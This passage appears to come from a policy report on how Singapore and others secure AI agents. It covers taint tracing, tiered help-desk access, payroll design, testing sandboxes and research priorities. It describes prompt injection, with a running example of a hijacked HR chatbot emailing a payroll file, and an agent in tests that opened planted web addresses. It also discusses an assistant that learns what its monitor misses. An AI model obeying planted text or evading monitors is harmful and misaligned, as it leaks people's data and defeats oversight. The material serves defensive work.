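CSA and FAR.AI conclude that security staff should assume an attacker can hijack any agent that reads untrusted material, and should limit what a hijacked agent can do. The risk also depends on how engineers arrange the agents. An agent that works in a loop may take in more planted text on every round. If one coordinating agent both reads outside material and controls the sensitive tools, an attacker needs to hijack only that agent. A fixed sequence of steps is safer for a predictable job but less flexible.

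#### Who is responsible

The paper assigns duties to a dozen groups, from model developers to regulators. The table applies some of them to the payroll theft.

| Group | Main duties in the paper | What this could mean for the payroll theft |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Make planning and tool use safe, and document the limits | Train the model to ignore commands in wiki pages |
| Vendors | Set safe limits and tell buyers about risks | Warn that the chatbot can email whatever it reads |
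| Companies that buy agents | Require audit trails, human oversight and clear liability | Agree in the contract who pays for a leak |
| In-house developers | Restrict tools and network access, and monitor the agent | Block emails to outside addresses |
| Users | Give clear goals and check approval requests | Very little, since she only asked about her payslip |

A company that uses an outside vendor's agent, built on another firm's model, can't inspect everything it depends on. The paper therefore proposes shared-responsibility agreements, like those for cloud computing, that specify which parts the provider and the customer must each secure. It acknowledges that responsibility for agents' failures is still unclear. It also proposes that regulators impose legal duties, including audit trails, human oversight of high-risk systems and penalties for harm, which would go further than Singapore's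 own guidance for agents.

Much of the paper's research agenda, including agent identity, repeatable tests and better logs, was already in the June 2025 research map. CSA and FAR.AI also propose procedures for shutting an agent down in stages, and an "agency risk" index that would estimate in real time how likely an agent is to do harm and how far the harm would spread. Engineers could use the agent's permissions to estimate the spread, but test scores are a poor guide to the likelihood of harm.

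CSA and FAR.AI also say that security teams already have too much advice. They list about 20 frameworks and guides, few of which give step-by-step instructions.

### Tracing untrusted data

CSA tried to supply more practical instructions itself. It released draft guidance on 22 October 2025 and took comments until the end of December (CSA, 2025). The final version, *Securing Agentic AI* (CSA, 2026), came out on 17 June 2026 as an addition to CSA's 2024 guidelines on AI security. It has the same title as the discussion paper but is a separate document. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the measures in the final guidance are voluntary.

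One of its methods is taint tracing. An engineer maps every route data can take through the system, marks any that comes from an untrusted source, and traces where it goes. In the payroll example, the marked data would pass from the wiki page into the chatbot's input and on to its email tool. The engineer could then block the tool from emailing outside addresses, or remove it, without guessing how an attacker might word the hidden text.

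The method works only if the engineer recognises that the wiki is untrusted, which is easy to overlook. Singapore's later governance framework gives an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted teams as its example of a source with low exposure to attack. That is reasonable if only those teams can edit it, but many companies let any employee edit the wiki.

### A help desk under the governance framework

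In January 2026 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched a broader framework in Davos (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), covers biased decisions and ordinary mistakes as well as security. It separates what an agent can do from how much it decides for itself, much as FDD separated least privilege from least agency.

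IMDA illustrates the framework with companies' accounts of their own agents. One comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that replaced its IT help desk software with an agent and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Dayos first scored each type of request on how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then set three levels of access:

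- **Password resets, access requests and status questions (60% of requests).** The agent acts once the employee confirms its proposal. A designated reviewer checks a sample biweekly.
- **Problems such as failed connections between programs (30%).** The agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, but a qualified engineer must approve it.
- **Security changes and updates to live systems (10%).** The agent doesn't touch these.

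A particular person is therefore responsible for checking the agent's work at the first two levels. IMDA would also give duties to others in the company. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may see. Product teams build, test and monitor them, security teams set basic protections and run regular test attacks, and users report faults. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to whoever is accountable for it. An employee generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than she has.

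At its lowest level, the Dayos scheme treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but an attacker who obtains a new password can copy files before anyone changes it back. Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the attacker made the request. The agent also judges how urgent and complex each request is, so an attacker could try to make a dangerous one look routine. The five-country guidance advises against letting an agent decide which of its actions need approval. Access to sensitive systems would fit better at the second level, where an engineer has to agree.

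Reviewers may stop paying attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. A reviewer who approves everything may be careless, or the agent's proposals may be good. The company could find out which by mixing in deliberately wrong proposals, but it would need more than a handful, because a reviewer who misses one bad proposal in five would still catch five out of five about 33% of the time (0.8^5).

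Another of IMDA's cases shows how a company could avoid the payroll theft. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, runs its payroll with an agent that never receives salaries or bank account numbers. These stay inside protected hardware, and the agent works with reference codes. Each month the HR director issues a credential that sets which records the agent may use and the most it may pay out. A planted instruction could still confuse the agent, but the agent would have no payroll file to send. This account comes from Terminal 3, which sells this kind of technology. The design also suits payroll because the task is nearly the same every month, whereas an email assistant has to read whatever arrives.

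### Test facilities and pilots, but no published budget

Google, CSA, GovTech and IMDA tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. They chose three possible government uses: checking digital services for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping citizens apply for social assistance.

In the social assistance tests, the agent often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered these details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use all the information it had. In the chatbot tests, the testers had a malicious chatbot put instructions in its replies, and in some cases the agent opened whatever web address it was told to. The exercise therefore found both a hijacking problem and a privacy problem that involved no attacker. IMDA's summary gives no failure rates, so readers can't use it to check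 whether a later agent does better.

Companies can have their agents tested in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. In one test, the consultancy Knovel Engineering checked whether staff at City Developments Limited, a property company, could use an internal agent to get information they weren't authorised to see. It used seven accounts and four areas of the business, for a total of 28 combinations. The testers approached forbidden subjects gradually. For example, a user with access only to property data would ask about a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. This would detect an agent that reveals too much to colleagues, but it doesn't test whether an outsider can plant instructions.

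GovTech is giving its own programmers access to coding agents in stages. In October 2025 it allowed them to use the agents on low-risk systems only, without connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. It is now extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow, and adding approved connections one at a time. Although this is a rollout rather than a research project, other governments could learn from its problems.

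The Australian Medicare breach increased the political pressure. At least three members of parliament asked how Singapore was managing such risks, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government was running trials of agents and reviewing its frameworks. Teo said officials were studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), which also notes that no government agency had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent.

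A week later, on 14 October, IMDA launched the first version of a starter kit for testing agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that the kit checks the tools an agent uses, the data it opens and the decisions it makes. This is more useful than checking only the final answer, because the HR chatbot could have answered the payslip question correctly while sending the payroll file to a stranger.

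IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation would help buyers who can't judge a tester's work themselves. It would help much less if firms could qualify by running old attacks that most models now resist.

Some of Singapore's other recent measures have less to do with securing agents. A new task force will strengthen defences against attackers who use AI (CNA, 2026, *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*). Singapore also has agreements with Microsoft (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*) and Anthropic (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*) on evaluating their models.

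No budget for agent security in Singapore had been found by early December. The starter kit still meets the definition of a programme, because IMDA is responsible for it and has produced a first version. CSA's recommendations and the governance framework are guidance.

### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

Singapore has also tried to influence what researchers elsewhere work on. In May 2026 it hosted a two-day scientific meeting, which led to a report in July. The report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and officials from the EU AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes. None of the listed contributors was from the American government. Everyone took part as an individual,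 so the report doesn't commit their employers to anything.

For agents, the report's priorities are:

- safer designs, and sandboxes that contain mistakes
- tests that better predict how reliable an agent will be in real use
- defences against prompt injection
- monitoring, with the ability to step in while an agent is working
- attacks on groups of agents to find their weaknesses
- ways to identify agents and trace their actions

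Most of these also appear among the first AI Forge challenges. The agreement is encouraging, but the groups behind such lists overlap. For instance, the head of the Frontier Model Forum helped steer the Singapore report, and people from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to it.

Bengio and colleagues call three subjects critical after the past year's developments: misuse of AI, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI that resists oversight. Hijacking isn't among them, so a funder who read only the summary might give less to defences against prompt injection than the list for agents would suggest.

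#### Attackers and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues discuss attackers and loss of control separately, but recommend some of the same research for both. They want better monitoring of agents after release, both to detect criminals who coordinate many agents and to check systems in which one AI oversees another, because people may struggle to verify that oversight.

Suppose a company uses a second model to monitor its email assistant. Instructions planted in a stranger's message might mislead both models, and an assistant with goals of its own might learn which actions the monitor doesn't flag. Research on testing the monitor would help in either case. Filters for planted text help only against the stranger's message, and tests that a model can't recognise as tests are mainly useful against an assistant that hides its goals. A funder with little money could reasonably start with monitoring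 and sandboxing, which reduce the harm from both threats.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, traceable identity and the ability to interrupt them. It compares how the United States, China, Singapore and the EU approach each one, and says methods for groups of agents and for agents' supply chains are still at the research stage. CSA and FAR.AI had earlier pointed to a study by The Future Society, a think tank, of how the EU's AI Act applies to agents. The Act covers AI generally and wasn't written specifically to secure agents.

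The Singapore Consensus comes with no research fund. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and developers need stronger incentives to use them. This weakens the case for treating agent security as mainly a research problem. For example, someone with the authority and a reason to change an HR chatbot's permissions could stop it from emailing strangers without any scientific advance.
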